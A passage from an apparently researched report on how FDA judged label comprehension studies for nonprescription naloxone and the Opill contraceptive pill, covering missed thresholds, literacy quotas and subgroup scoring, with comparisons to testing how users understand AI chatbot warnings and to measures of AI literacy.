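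FDA's reviewers also found scoring mistakes. The contractors had accepted "call 911" as an answer to the question about repeating doses, and had passed 10 people on the combined score despite marking them lower on at least one of the three steps. The reviewers concluded that neither mistake changed a result, but they thought the contractors should have scored from the full transcripts because the interviewers' notes did not always match what the transcripts recorded. When they reread the transcripts of people who had failed on calling 911, they found three who should have passed. Adding those three would bring the total to 644 correct answers, still below the threshold.

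### Several messages at once

When 90% of people understand each message on a label, the share who understand every message depends on whether the same people misunderstand them all. If the same tenth of the public misunderstands every message, 90% understand the whole label, but far fewer do if different people misunderstand each one.

| Messages, each understood by 90% | Fewest who could understand all | If mistakes are independent | Most who could understand all |
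|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 81% | 90% |
| 3 | 70% | 73% | 90% |
| 5 | 50% | 59% | 90% |
| 10 | 0% | 35% | 90% |

Separate thresholds cannot show where in this range a label falls. FDA's study measured it directly with a *composite*, a single score for getting several messages right. It found that 74.6% of people got all five naloxone steps right. Multiplying the five separate rates gives 73%, so the mistakes were only slightly concentrated in the same people. People who got the 911 step wrong scored about 13% lower on the remaining objectives.

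The result for the three-step composite is harder to explain. Participants failed the separate scores for checking, giving a dose and calling 911 a total of 112 times. Even if each failure came from a different person, 598 people (84%) should have passed the composite, but only 576 did. At least 22 people therefore failed the composite after passing each step on its own. Seven participants described giving the dose before checking the person, so they included both steps but in the wrong order. The scorers also seem to have treated the phone call differently in the two scores. Of the 134 people who failed the composite, 61 had not mentioned calling 911, compared with 25 of those who failed the separate 911 objective.

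FDA did not give the failed composite much weight. Its reviewers argued that composites are hard to meet and that companies rarely use them without a specific safety reason. Of the 180 people who failed the five-step composite, 97 left out only one step. A participant may understand every step but forget to say one aloud. Some who failed, for example, said they would wait for the ambulance, which suggests they expected someone to call for one.

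This is a fair criticism of the measurement, but FDA itself had made the composite a primary objective, and an overdose is a strong case for one. A composite makes sense when one person needs all the messages. Few people are pregnant, have liver disease and take a blood thinner, so a label can warn each group separately and a study can test each warning separately. An overdose victim needs the same rescuer to carry out every step. Similarly, a chatbot user needs both parts of a notice that warns about made-up answers and says to check medical ones with a pharmacist. Someone who took in only the first part would not know what to do about it.

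Yang and colleagues reach a similar view of the naloxone label, which they found conveyed single actions better than the complete sequence.

### Why did FDA accept the label?

Of the 69 people who got the 911 step wrong, 25 never mentioned calling. The other 44 said they would call, but only after waiting to see what the drug did. Some would call if the person did not wake up, and others once the person did. Waiting wastes time in an overdose, though it is sensible for many other medical problems. FDA also suspected that some participants understood the instruction but did not want to follow it, because people who use illegal drugs may fear the police. Rewording the label would do little to change their reluctance.

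FDA concluded that companies could use the label as it was. Its reviewers gave several reasons, and some are more convincing than others.

One was that the result came close, with a measured rate above 90% and a lower bound that missed by only about two points. But a label that 90.3% of people understand would pass a study of this size only about 4% of the time, so we can learn little from a near miss about whether the label was unlucky. To show with 80% power that such a label clears 90%, FDA would have needed to interview nearly 78,000 people.

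The reviewers also found that 22 of the 69 mentioned calling 911 in answer to two other questions later in the interview. Counting all 22 would bring the total to 663, and the message would pass. But the objective was to call *immediately*, and a person who mentions 911 in a later answer has not necessarily understood that part. The reviewers did not change the official score, but they took the later answers as a sign that most people knew they should call at some point.

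FDA gave extra weight to people who already knew about naloxone because they are the most likely buyers. They scored 92.5%, compared with 87.7% for people who did not know about it, but their lower bound of about 89% would still have missed the threshold. Their higher score may also reflect what they had learned elsewhere more than what they learned from the label, and making naloxone easier to buy was meant to reach people without that knowledge.

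The most convincing reason was the drug's benefit. If companies could not sell naloxone over the counter, some people who overdosed would have none. Someone who gives a dose but calls for help too late still helps the victim more than someone without naloxone, so the reviewers thought it might be reasonable to accept a lower bound of 88%.

Severity therefore affected the decision twice, in opposite directions. FDA set its highest threshold for the message to call for help, because failing to call could be fatal. It was then willing to accept a result below that threshold, because an untreated overdose could also be fatal. Judgments made after seeing the results are usually suspect, but this one is easier to accept because FDA published the original threshold, the shortfall and its reasons, so that anyone could disagree.

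FDA had made exceptions before. Charles Ganley, then a senior official in its drug center, told an industry conference that success is "not always defined by reaching some threshold," The Pink Sheet Daily's *Some OTC Switch Benefits Are Intangible, But Influential* reported. He cited Prilosec OTC, an omeprazole product that FDA approved in 2003 even though it had missed some thresholds in its last actual use study. Ganley said the company had shown that people were using it correctly.

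Eric Brass, who once chaired FDA's advisory committee and co-wrote the review of drug labels with Catlin, goes further. In his slides for an FDA webinar, *The Future of the Drug Facts Label*, he argues that a product should not be kept off the market just because some people cannot use it correctly. He asks whether those people would be harmed if they tried, or would simply not choose the product. A comprehension rate counts both groups in the same way, although the second loses only the benefit of the drug. His argument is strongest when buyers can tell in advance that they cannot use a product correctly, and weaker when they misunderstand without realizing it, as did the 44 people who planned to wait before calling 911.

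FDA asked companies that wanted to sell naloxone to try making the 911 step clearer, such as with bold or colored text or an added explanation. If they tested alternatives and none did better, they could use the wording that had missed the threshold.

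## Who has to be in the sample?

Whether the naloxone label passed depended partly on whom the contractors interviewed. FDA reported that 94.7% of participants with normal literacy understood that they had to call 911 immediately, compared with 81.4% of those with limited literacy, who made up a third of the sample. If only 13% of the sample had had limited literacy, the overall rate would have been about 93%, and the message would have cleared its 90% threshold without the label being any clearer.

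### All comers

FDA wants comprehension studies to be open to anyone who could use the drug, whatever their age, sex, illnesses or other medicines. Nobody takes the drug during the study, so there is no medical reason to turn people away. A company has to justify each exclusion in its protocol. FDA's example of an acceptable exclusion is someone who cannot read and understand English.

The naloxone contractors excluded more people than that, turning away adults who had trained as health professionals, who had a household member working for a drug maker, health insurer or marketing research firm, or who had taken part in a research study in the past year. These people would probably have scored better than the public, so leaving them out makes the test harder to pass. The contractors also excluded anyone who seemed drunk or high. This is harder to defend because people may well read the label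 in that state, although an intoxicated person can't properly consent to an interview.

### How many people with limited literacy?

FDA typically asks that about a third of participants have limited literacy, a figure based on a 2003 national survey. More recently, NCES, the federal government's education statistics agency, found that 28% of working-age adults scored at Level 1 or below in 2023, up from 19% in 2017 (*U.S. Adults Score on Par With International Average in Literacy Skills*, 2024). Adults at Level 1 can find information on a page but can answer only simple, one-step questions, according to a note on adult literacy from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences.

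The two surveys are not directly comparable, and the newer one leaves out people over 65, who take a lot of medicines. Even so, a third still looks about right. A company that updated its target in 2017 would have aimed for about a fifth, which would have been too low by 2023.

FDA also wants the limited-literacy participants spread evenly across reading levels from fourth to eighth grade, presumably so that a company does not fill its quota with people just below the cut-off. It advises companies to write the label at a fourth- to fifth-grade level.

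### Reading 66 words aloud

Most of these studies measure literacy with the Rapid Estimate of Adult Literacy in Medicine (REALM). The participant reads 66 common medical words aloud, in order of increasing difficulty, and the interviewer counts how many they pronounce correctly. Aker, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Health Literacy in Virtual Environments*, give the equivalent school grades:

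| Words read correctly | Reading level |
|---|---|
| 0–18 | Third grade or below |
| 19–44 | Fourth to sixth grade |
| 45–60 | Seventh to eighth grade |
| 61–66 | Ninth grade or above |

Limited literacy therefore means a score of 60 or lower. FDA's Opill document uses "below 60" instead, so a person who scored exactly 60 would have limited literacy in the naloxone study and normal literacy in the Opill studies. Teenagers take REALM-Teen, which has different words and a cut-off that depends on their school grade.

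REALM measures pronunciation. People who struggle to pronounce words usually struggle to understand a text, but people with poor comprehension may still pronounce words well. *Internet Usage by Low-Literacy Adults Seeking Health Information* describes adult learners who had tested at third- to eighth-grade reading levels when they joined a literacy program. They scored much higher on REALM than those levels predicted, perhaps because they were good at sounding out words they did not understand.

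FDA's advisers discussed this when they reviewed Opill in May 2023. HBW Insight's *Advisory Panel Members On Unanimous Vote* quotes the dermatologist Elma Baron, who was worried that the studies included so few people with limited literacy. Baron was somewhat reassured that REALM may have missed some of them, but if it did, the normal-literacy group included people who read poorly, and the gaps that FDA reported between the two groups are probably too small. Another adviser, the health literacy researcher Cynthia Baur, pointed out that limited literacy and limited health literacy are different, and asked companies to be clear about which one they measure.

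REALM also does not test numeracy, and NCES found that 34% of adults scored at the lowest levels in it. For a label that requires arithmetic, such as a dose based on weight, FDA suggests using the Test of Functional Health Literacy in Adults instead.

FDA calls education "not a reliable substitute" for a literacy test, though it is cheaper to ask about. The naloxone study supports this. Of the 185 adults with limited literacy, 134 had finished high school, and 10 of those had at least a four-year degree. Of the 93 adults who had not finished high school, 42 had normal literacy. Recruiting only people without a diploma would have missed nearly three quarters of the adults with limited literacy.

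### Finding people who read poorly

Few people with limited literacy volunteer for studies, partly because they would have to read consent forms. Companies therefore set a quota for this group that is higher than the share who would volunteer unprompted, and recruit in particular places.

The naloxone contractors recruited opioid users and their friends and families by working with community organizations in four areas, advertising online and asking participants to refer others. For teenagers and the general public, they used market research firms with experience in recruiting people who read poorly. FDA's *Naloxone Label Comprehension Questionnaire to Optimize the Drug Facts Label* describes the plan for the teenagers. Recruiters telephoned parents, then asked the teenager about their average school grades as a rough guide to literacy. The teenager took REALM-Teen, a literacy test, on arrival.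 If the study no longer needed teenagers at their literacy level, the interviewer said they had been selected for a shorter version, gave them the same $40 as everyone else and sent them home.

Drug makers also test some prescription leaflets, and they recruit in similar ways. *An Innovative Health Literacy Approach Designed to Improve Patient Understanding* (Jacobson, Faughnan and colleagues, 2021) describes how Merck tested a leaflet for a drug against *C. diff*, a gut infection. Recruiters used a national database and added people from literacy centers and senior centers. They screened everyone with one question, "How confident are you filling out medical forms by yourself?", and confirmed the result with a longer test after the interview. Merck wanted 25% of participants to have limited literacy, and 14 of the 59 (24%) did.

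Even these methods miss the people who read worst. Aker and colleagues, some of whom work for a firm that has run more than 1,000 such studies, say that people with extremely limited literacy rarely volunteer. Under the naloxone plan, interviewers were also to stop if a teenager's questions showed that the teenager could not understand the consent form. The scores for limited literacy therefore come from people who read poorly but well enough to get through the paperwork.

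Because these are all convenience samples, the real uncertainty can be larger than the confidence interval. For calling 911, the interval runs from 87.9% to 92.4%, which allows about two points on either side for chance. Cutting the share of people with limited literacy from 33% to 13% would move the measured rate by more than that, 2.7 points. Interviewing more people of the same kind would only narrow the interval around the wrong number. A quota corrects for literacy because the company measures it, but not for unmeasured differences such as patience or an interest in medicine.

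Opill's maker fell short of a third in every study that FDA reviewed:

| Opill study | Participants | Limited literacy |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension of the label | 477 | 26% |
| Comprehension of the leaflet | 551 | 25% |
| Self-selection, general | 1,772 | 13% |
| Self-selection, women who have had breast cancer | 206 | 5% |

The last two failures caused different problems. In the general self-selection study, 13% was about 230 people, enough to analyze separately, and the company could have given their answers more weight in the average. In the breast cancer study, 5% was 10 people, and the company had planned for 50. Even if all 10 had decided correctly, the lower bound would have been only 69%. FDA accepts that people with a particular illness are harder to find, and such studies often reach only 15% to 18%. But it concluded that this study might considerably overstate how well the public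 would do.

The company ran the label and breast cancer studies by video and excluded anyone without a desktop or laptop computer. People with less money and schooling are more likely to have only a phone, so this rule probably excluded many of the people the company needed more of. The rule wasn't technically necessary. Aker and colleagues gave REALM by video to 202 adults on whatever device they owned, including phones, and the scores closely matched earlier in-person scores (correlation of 0.92).

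### How large are the gaps?

The naloxone label did worse among people with limited literacy on every message. In the table, bold marks a lower bound below the threshold.

| Naloxone message | Threshold | Normal literacy | Limited literacy | Lower bound, limited literacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call 911 immediately | 90% | 94.7% | 81.4% | **75.9%** |
| Check for an overdose | 85% | 97.9% | 91.6% | 87.3% |
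| Give a dose | 85% | 99.8% | 94.9% | 91.3% |
| Repeat doses | 85% | 97.3% | 86.9% | **81.9%** |
| Stay until help arrives | 85% | 95.1% | 83.1% | **77.7%** |
| First three steps together | 85% | 87.9% | 67.5% | **61.2%** |
| Use for an opioid overdose | 80% | 98.1% | 93.2% | 89.3% |
| Signs of an overdose | 80% | 98.1% | 87.3% | 82.4% |

Six of the eight objectives passed in the whole sample. Among people with normal literacy, seven would have passed, and the eighth would have missed by 0.3 points. Among people with limited literacy, only four would have passed.

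FDA's reviewers expected people with limited literacy to score about 10 points lower, and they saw no group of significant concern. The gap on calling 911 was only 13 points, but people with limited literacy got that step wrong more than three times as often as everyone else (18.6% compared with 5.3%).

The size of a gap also depends on the scoring. These rates include "acceptable" answers. For questions about the product's purpose, the gap is 5 points when acceptable answers count and 31 points when only strictly correct answers do (70.6% against 39.2%). A company that reports only lenient scores can make it look as if different groups understand a label much more equally than they do.

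FDA also broke down the results for Opill by age.

| Opill message | Normal literacy | Limited literacy | Ages 11–14 | Ages 15–17 | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not an emergency contraceptive | 81% | 56% | 57% | 73% | 80% |
| Use a condom for two days after a late or missed pill | 88% | 71% | 66% | 89% | 86% |
| Use a condom for two days after vomiting or severe diarrhea | 90% | 71% | 74% | 92% | 86% |
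| Use a condom for the first two days | Not reported | Not reported | 80% | 94% | 87% |
| Start the next pack without a break | Not reported | Not reported | 78% | 96% | 94% |

The youngest girls did much worse than adults on all five messages, while those aged 15 to 17 did better than adults on four. Grouping everyone under 18 together would have hidden the younger girls' difficulties. In the naloxone study, teenagers aged 15 to 17 also scored 4 to 9 points higher than the opioid users and their associates on three measures. On Opill's breast cancer warning, adults scored lower than the full sample (79% against 84%), so the teenagers must have raised the average.

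In the study of Opill's leaflet, FDA found no substantial difference in comprehension between teenagers and adults. Comprehension still differed by literacy, with gaps of 15 to 24 points on the four messages FDA singled out.

### Should the threshold apply to each group?

FDA compares the whole sample's result with the threshold and sets no separate threshold for people with limited literacy, so high scores among good readers can offset low scores among poor readers. If a third of the public has limited literacy and everyone else understands a message perfectly, the average reaches 90% even if only 70% of the limited-literacy group understands it.

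An average is useful for estimating how many buyers will misunderstand the label, and so how much harm to expect. But the regulation says that "individuals of low comprehension" must be likely to understand the label, and an average does not test that. About 124 people in the Opill label study had limited literacy, and 56% of them understood that the pill is not an emergency contraceptive. The 95% interval is roughly 47% to 65%, so the company could not show that most people with limited literacy would understand the message.

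People with limited literacy scored lower on every naloxone message, so the misunderstandings fall repeatedly on the same group. These people may also be less likely to notice a mistake later by reading about the drug elsewhere.

Applying the threshold to each group would require more interviews. Suppose that 95% of every group really understand a message, that each group has to clear 90%, and that the company wants an 80% chance that all of them pass. The sample-size formula used for a single threshold then gives these numbers, if no one belongs to two groups:

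| Groups that must each pass | People per group | Total interviews |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | 239 |
| 2 | 297 | 594 |
| 4 | 352 | 1,408 |

The number of people needed per group rises with the number of groups, because each extra group is another chance to fail. Recruitment could cost more than the interviews. If one group makes up 5% of volunteers, recruiters would have to screen about 7,000 people to find 352 of its members.

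The bigger problem is that many labels could not pass a strict 90% rule for every group at any sample size. If people with limited literacy score 10 points lower, as FDA expects, only 87% of them will understand a message that 97% of everyone else understands. Such a rule would prevent some useful drugs from being sold without a prescription, including to the people it was meant to protect. Paul Pisarik, another of FDA's advisers on Opill, expected the pill to work less well for teenagers and people with limited literacy, but still better than anything else they could buy without a prescription.

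A better rule would combine a threshold for the whole sample with a lower one for each group, such as 90% and 80%. If 87% of people with limited literacy understand a message, a company needs about 233 of them for an 80% chance of clearing the lower threshold. A study of 700 people with a third limited literacy already includes that many, so the rule would add few or no interviews. For naloxone, an 80% minimum would have flagged the 911 step, the composite and the instruction to stay until help arrives, even though that instruction had passed comfortably on the average.

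Merck did something similar for its leaflets, aiming for at least 80% in every group of consumers. Jacobson and colleagues explain that the figure comes from school grading, where 80% is a B. On the *C. diff* leaflet, people with limited literacy answered an average of 90% of the questions correctly, and the others 97%. However, these averages don't measure the share of people who understood a given message, and only 14 people had limited literacy.

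### Who are the equivalent groups for an AI product?

A test of a chatbot notice also needs to look separately at people who read poorly, because the notice is text, and at young teenagers if the product is open to them. The Opill results suggest reporting ages 11 to 14 separately from ages 15 to 17.

Including second-language readers matters more in chatbot studies than in drug studies. Because the label is in English, drug studies can leave out people who do not read English. A chatbot will often answer in the user's own language, so people excluded from a drug study may use a chatbot every day.

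Testing their literacy is difficult because REALM does not carry over easily into other languages. Korean spelling follows pronunciation closely, for example, so reading a word aloud would show little about whether someone understands it. *Health Literacy Level and Comprehension of Prescription and Nonprescription Drug Information* (Kim, Suh and colleagues, 2022) therefore used a Korean version that asks people whether they know each word. People who scored low on it also reported knowing fewer of the words on drug labels, but both measures are nearly the same, since each relies on people saying which words they know. On multiple-choice questions that tested understanding of prescription instructions, the main predictors of mistakes were age and education.

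People in distress may be the hardest group to include. Someone who asks a chatbot about suicide or a frightening symptom could be harmed more by a false answer than most users, and probably can't read a disclosure carefully. Researchers cannot ethically interview people during a crisis. They could work with clinics and support organizations to recruit people who have recently been through one, much as Opill's maker recruited women who had had breast cancer, but they would probably have the same trouble finding enough of them.

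A developer also has to consider people who know little about AI, and a reading test will not identify them. A lawyer could pronounce all 66 REALM words and still think that "AI can make mistakes" refers to typing errors.

### Can a test find people with low AI literacy?

The easiest way to find them would be to ask people how well they understand AI, as most published measures do. *A systematic review of AI literacy scales* (Lintner, 2024) found 16 scales, of which 13 relied on self-ratings and only 3 tested what people could do.

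Self-ratings are at most weakly correlated with test scores. Verí (2026), in *Beyond AI Literacy*, pooled three studies that used both measures and found a correlation of 0.055, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. All three studies came from one research program, so this evidence is limited, but a different team also found weak correlations. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *How to Assess AI Literacy*, gave 288 Taiwanese teachers 15 self-rating items and 25 multiple-choice questions on the same four areas, and found correlations from 0.07 to 0.24. Some teachers overestimated themselves and others underestimated themselves.

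A correlation that low makes self-ratings nearly useless for recruiting. Suppose a developer wants the third of the public with the lowest AI literacy and recruits the third who rate themselves lowest. If both measures follow a bell curve, about 36% of the recruits will be in the target third, compared with 33% of people picked at random. The developer will also miss everyone who wrongly thinks they understand AI, and they are probably among those who most need the notice.

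Several newer tests ask questions that have right answers:

| Test | Length | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| GLAT | 20 questions | 355 university students |
| AICOS | 51 questions | 514 German-speaking adults |
| AICOS-S | 12 questions | 2,131 German-speaking adults |
| Klein-Avraham and colleagues' knowledge scale | 26 questions | 800 internet users in Israel |

GLAT scores predicted people's performance on tasks with a generative AI tool better than their self-ratings did, which is some evidence that the test measures something practical. Klein-Avraham and colleagues found that people who knew more about how to judge knowledge claims trusted generative AI less. If that holds elsewhere, people with low scores may be the most inclined to believe a false answer.

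AICOS-S is the closest equivalent to the REALM test used in drug studies, because it is short and has norms for the general adult population. The median score is 8 out of 12, and a score of 4 marks roughly the bottom 15%. But that cut-off only ranks people against other German speakers, whereas REALM's corresponds to a reading level. A US developer would need American norms, and a higher cut-off if it wanted to classify a third of its sample as having low AI literacy.

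It would also need evidence that people with low scores misunderstand AI notices more often. The naloxone and Opill studies showed that people with low REALM scores misunderstood drug labels more often. A developer could test this cheaply by giving AICOS-S and a reading test to everyone in its first rounds of interviews. If low AICOS-S scores were not associated with more misunderstanding after accounting for reading level, a quota for low scorers would have little value.

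## What happens when a label misses its threshold?

Opill is the first daily contraceptive pill sold without a prescription in the United States. FDA approved it for nonprescription sale in July 2023, even though its label had missed half of its comprehension thresholds. FDA has published its analysis of the studies, the minutes of its advisers' meeting and the memo explaining the decision, so outsiders can follow how it reasoned about the missed thresholds.

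FDA first approved norgestrel, the hormone in Opill, as a prescription contraceptive in 1973, and its maker stopped selling it in 2005 for commercial reasons. In 2015 HRA Pharma, which Perrigo now owns, began asking FDA what it would take to sell the pill over the counter. FDA already accepted that the pill prevents pregnancy when women take it properly, but HRA Pharma had to show that women would take it properly with only the label to guide them.

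Opill's timing rules are a lot to convey on a label. Hormone levels are almost back to baseline 24 hours after a tablet, so a woman has to take Opill at about the same time every day. If she is more than three hours late, she needs to use a condom for the next two days. Unlike a couple who skip a condom, a woman who takes Opill at irregular hours may not know she has taken a risk.

### Seven misses out of fourteen

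HRA Pharma chose 14 primary objectives for the comprehension study and gave each a threshold of 90%. Its protocol required the label to pass all of them. FDA based its analysis on 477 people, so an objective needed 443 correct answers for its lower confidence bound to reach 90%. Bold marks lower bounds below 90%.

| Message | Measured rate | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Take one tablet every day | 99.2% | 97.9% |
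| Take it at the same time every day | 97.5% | 95.6% |
| Get medical help if your skin or eyes turn yellow | 97.5% | 95.6% |
| Take a late or missed tablet as soon as you remember | 97.1% | 95.1% |
| Keep taking it when you bleed | 96.4% | 94.4% |
| Get medical help for severe pain in the lower belly | 93.9% | 91.4% |
| Do not use with other hormonal birth control | 93.5% | 90.9% |
| Start the next pack without a break | 91.6% | **88.8%** |
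| Use a condom for the first two days | 87.2% | **83.9%** |
| Ask a doctor first if you bleed between periods | 86.0% | **82.5%** |
| Use a condom for two days after vomiting or severe diarrhea | 85.1% | **81.6%** |
| Do not use if you have or ever had breast cancer | 83.7% | **80.0%** |
| After a late or missed tablet, return to your usual time | 83.2% | **79.6%** |
| Use a condom for two days after a late or missed tablet | 83.2% | **79.6%** |

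The company assumed in its planning that 92.5% of people would answer correctly, which gave each message slightly less than an even chance of passing. If the results were independent, the label would have had less than a 1 in 16,000 chance of passing all 14. The real scores were much more spread out than the company assumed, but requiring all 14 messages to pass only makes sense for a company that expects to score well above the threshold on each one.

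People understood what to do on an ordinary day better than what to do when something goes wrong. A woman who misses a tablet has to take it at once, go back to her usual time the next day, and use a condom for two days. Nearly everyone understood that she should take the tablet, but about one in six got the second step wrong, and about one in six got the third wrong. FDA did not report how many people understood all three steps, but given the separate rates, it must be between 63% and 83%.

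The study's lowest-scoring message, which isn't in the table, was that Opill is not an emergency contraceptive, or "morning after" pill, and does not work if taken after unprotected sex. Only 76% understood this, and many of those who got it wrong thought the question was about a missed tablet. FDA had told HRA Pharma to make this message a primary objective, but the company left it as a secondary one, so it had no threshold. Comparing scores with thresholds is of limited use if the company can decide which messages have them.

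### How one warning weakened another

The breast cancer warning scored 84%, which was especially worrying because FDA gives that warning as its example of a message that deserves a 90% threshold. FDA's analysts read the transcripts to find out what had gone wrong.

Interviewers described a woman who had had breast cancer. Participants had to decide whether she could use Opill and point to what the label said about it. Two warnings might seem to apply. One was not to use Opill if you had ever had breast cancer, and the other was to ask a doctor before use if you had ever had "any cancer." Many participants found the second warning and stopped looking.

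The FDA printed 19 of the wrong answers. In nearly all of them, the participant first says that the woman should not use the pill, then says that she should ask a doctor. Two quote the correct warning but also mention asking a doctor.

FDA marked these answers wrong because people need to take "do not use" literally. Many people can't see a doctor quickly, and a woman who thinks the decision is up to her doctor may start taking the pill while she waits for an appointment. That concern is fair, but someone who answers "not okay, ask a doctor" is much less likely to come to harm than someone who thinks the pill is fine, and the 84% score counts both answers as wrong. The score would be easier to interpret if FDA had also reported how many people said the woman could take the pill.

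Changing one phrase might have fixed the problem. FDA had advised HRA Pharma to change "any cancer" to "other types of cancer" so that the two warnings would no longer overlap, but the company did not.

A chatbot notice could fail in the same way. Suppose one sentence tells users not to rely on the chatbot for drug doses, and another tells them to check important answers. Some users will conclude that they may ask about doses as long as they check. Testing each sentence separately would miss this, so the developer should test the whole notice at once.

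### Two accounts of the same interviews

The company later published its own analysis, *Label comprehension study for a proposed over-the-counter progestin-only pill* (Grindlay, Bradford and colleagues, 2025). Among 703 people, nine of the 14 primary messages met the threshold, and the other five had measured comprehension rates of at least 85%. The abstract calls the label "well-understood" but does not mention that the protocol required all 14 to pass.

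Most of the difference comes from who and what the company and FDA counted. The 226 extra people in the company's analysis were mainly women who had had breast cancer. They had already been interviewed about whether Opill was suitable for them before they answered the comprehension questions. FDA left them out because they were no longer seeing the label for the first time, as a shopper would. Excluding them seems right, particularly for the warning about breast cancer.

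FDA and the company also scored some answers differently. The company scored the breast cancer warning at 88%, which still missed the threshold. It scored the warning about bleeding between periods at 93%, with a lower bound of 90%, while FDA's reviewers scored it at 86%. FDA wrote that its rescoring did not substantially change any primary result, but the bleeding warning passed under the company's scoring and failed under FDA's. On emergency contraception, FDA's reviewers scored the label slightly higher than the company did, at 76% compared with 74%.

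### Did women who should avoid the pill avoid it?

Women who have had breast cancer probably know more about hormones than the average participant in a comprehension study, so FDA asked HRA Pharma for a separate self-selection study of 206 of these women. Each read the label and said whether Opill was okay for her to use.

By FDA's count, 195 of the 206 (95%) correctly said no, and the lower bound of 91% cleared the 90% threshold. The company's figure was 97% because it counted five more women as correct. Four of them had said they would need to ask a doctor, which FDA counted as a wrong answer. A doctor had once told the fifth that she could take hormonal birth control, and the company's panel of three physicians had decided, two to one, that the pill was suitable for her.

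The result is less secure than it looks. Four women turned the pill down for reasons unrelated to their cancer, and counting them as wrong lowers the rate to 93% and the lower bound to 88%, below the threshold. Very few of the women had limited literacy, which probably raised the scores. None of the six women whom both sides counted as wrong showed any sign of noticing a warning that applied to her.

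The results of the actual use study, ACCESS, were much worse. Before anyone could buy the pill, 1,772 people read the label and decided whether it was right for them. Sources differ on how many of the people it was unsuitable for declined it. The published figures come from *Evaluation of consumer self-selection*, by Sober, Bradford and colleagues.

| Count | Should not have chosen the pill | Correctly declined | Deselection rate |
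|---|---|---|---|
| HRA Pharma, in its application | 78 | 66 | 85% |
| Sober and colleagues | 102 | 66 | 65% |
| FDA | 92 | 25 | 27% |

Much of the difference between FDA's results and the company's comes from people who said the pill was okay for them and then did not buy it. The company counted them as having declined. FDA used their first answer, because people also decide not to buy drugs because of the price. FDA also disagreed with some of the company's decisions about who was medically suitable.

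Sober and colleagues conclude that the label lets 98% of potential users choose correctly. By their count, only 36 of 1,772 people wrongly said the pill was okay for them, and only one of the 36, who had had breast cancer, might have been harmed by taking it. But most of the 1,772 could safely take the pill, so they could not have made this mistake. By the same count, about a third of the people the label was meant to stop did make it.

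Women with unexplained bleeding did particularly badly. This can be a sign of cancer or of a pregnancy outside the womb, so the label had an instruction to ask a doctor first. Of 25 participants who had such bleeding and had not spoken to a doctor, 17 said the pill was okay for them to use. With so few people, the true rate could be from under half to about 85%. The study's design was also partly responsible, since participants could not leave, ask a doctor and come back to decide.

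Fewer participants (14) had a history of cancer, but their choices were no better. Under the version of the label in use at the time, no one who had ever had cancer was supposed to use the pill, yet 11 of the 14 said it was okay for them. Three of the 11 had cancers that the hormone might affect, two of them breast cancer. Two of those three tried to buy the pill, and the researchers had to stop them.

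### More tablets than the pharmacy had handed out

ACCESS then followed 883 people who took Opill home for up to 24 weeks. It was HRA Pharma's second attempt, after a faulty electronic diary ended an earlier study. Participants paid $10 for a month's supply and recorded their tablets in a new diary on their phones.

When FDA checked the data, it found that 261 participants (30%) had recorded taking more tablets than they had received. Of the others, 39% had reported taking more than one tablet on at least one day, and some had reported as many as five (Murry, 2023, *Decisional Memorandum*).

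Hardly anyone thinks they really took that many tablets. The diary made over-reporting easy. It opened each day's entry a day late, let people fill in up to ten days at once, and asked up to four times whether they had taken another tablet. It kept sending reminders after their tablets had run out. Participants also earned money for each day they completed, whether or not they reported a tablet. HRA Pharma suspected that some kept filling in the diary for the money without buying more pills, but FDA considered this speculation. One to three years later, the company interviewed 76 of the 261. Almost half said they had over-reported by accident, and 23 said they were recording extra birth control they had.

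As a result, nobody knows how regularly people took the pill. By the company's count, participants took a tablet on 93% of days. If everyone who over-reported counts as wrong, the figure drops to 62%. FDA found one objective most informative, the share of people who took the pill on at least 85% of days. That share missed its 85% threshold even on the company's figures, which had a lower bound of 82%. FDA's strictest count put it at 49%.

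### Why did the advisers and FDA approve it?

FDA took the application to two of its advisory committees in May 2023. According to FDA's *Final Summary Minutes of the Joint Meeting* (2023), all 17 voting members agreed that the benefits of selling Opill without a prescription outweighed the risks.

The advisers thought harm was unlikely. One said that a woman who has had breast cancer is almost always under an oncologist's care and will have heard that she should avoid hormones. Another pointed out that 72% of participants with unexplained bleeding did report it to a health professional. FDA had looked at similar data and worried about the quarter or so who did not. Adolescents and people with limited literacy had the most trouble with the label, but the advisers argued that they also had the most to gain from easier access because they were at the highest risk of unintended pregnancy.

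The evidence from the consumer studies seems to have had little to do with the unanimous vote. Murry, then deputy director of FDA's nonprescription drugs office, wrote that members generally based their votes on clinical or earlier scientific experience and on the potential benefit to public health. They did not express much concern about the problems with the studies.

Murry argued for approval by comparing the contraceptive with what women were already doing. About half of the roughly 6 million US pregnancies each year are unintended. The standard measure of a contraceptive is the Pearl Index, the number of pregnancies among 100 women who use it for a year. Murry took 4.4 as a reasonable estimate from ACCESS, with a confidence interval from 1.9 to 8.8, and expected about 7 or somewhat more in ordinary use. The figure for condoms and spermicides is between 14 and 28. Of the ACCESS participants,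 35% were using no contraception when they joined. FDA's analysts estimated that 38% to 41% of participants would have become pregnant within a year with the methods they had been using.

On those numbers, an Opill label that leaves one person in six unsure about condoms after a missed tablet will lead to some avoidable pregnancies, but probably far fewer than the pill prevents. Even if the worst reading of the diaries was correct, Murry expected Opill to modestly improve on the existing situation.

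Some of the memo's reassurance is weaker. To partly make up for the unreliable diaries, Murry cites the comprehension study, in which more than 90% understood that they had to take the pill daily and at the same time. But comprehension does not predict behavior, as FDA's own guidance warns. Murry also writes that the label met its thresholds for most endpoints, although FDA counted seven out of 14. The memo names only two messages that fell short, and one of them, the emergency contraception warning, had no threshold.

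FDA's reviewers recommended an addition to the packaging for each of those messages. One was a reminder about back-up contraception on the blister pack, which a woman sees every time she takes a tablet and is probably looking at when she notices that she has missed one. The other was a statement on the front of the box that Opill is not an emergency contraceptive. HRA Pharma agreed to both, but the memo does not mention any test of them. The warning about bleeding had also changed since its test. HRA Pharma had removed the word "unexplained" from the version in the comprehension study and put it back in the version it submitted for approval.

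### Is a threshold that a label can miss still a threshold?

FDA wrote in its briefing document for the advisers that "success thresholds are targets—and not automatic 'hard stops.'" If a label misses one, FDA considers how the misunderstanding would affect people when it judges overall benefits and risks.

One objection to accepting a label that misses its threshold is that the threshold then no longer sets a minimum. FDA accepted naloxone's label after it missed two thresholds and Opill's after it missed seven. A company that sees this may decide that rewording a warning isn't worth the delay. FDA also never stated how low a score would have been too low. A regulator that decides what a miss means only after seeing it may treat a popular product more leniently than an unpopular one with the same results.

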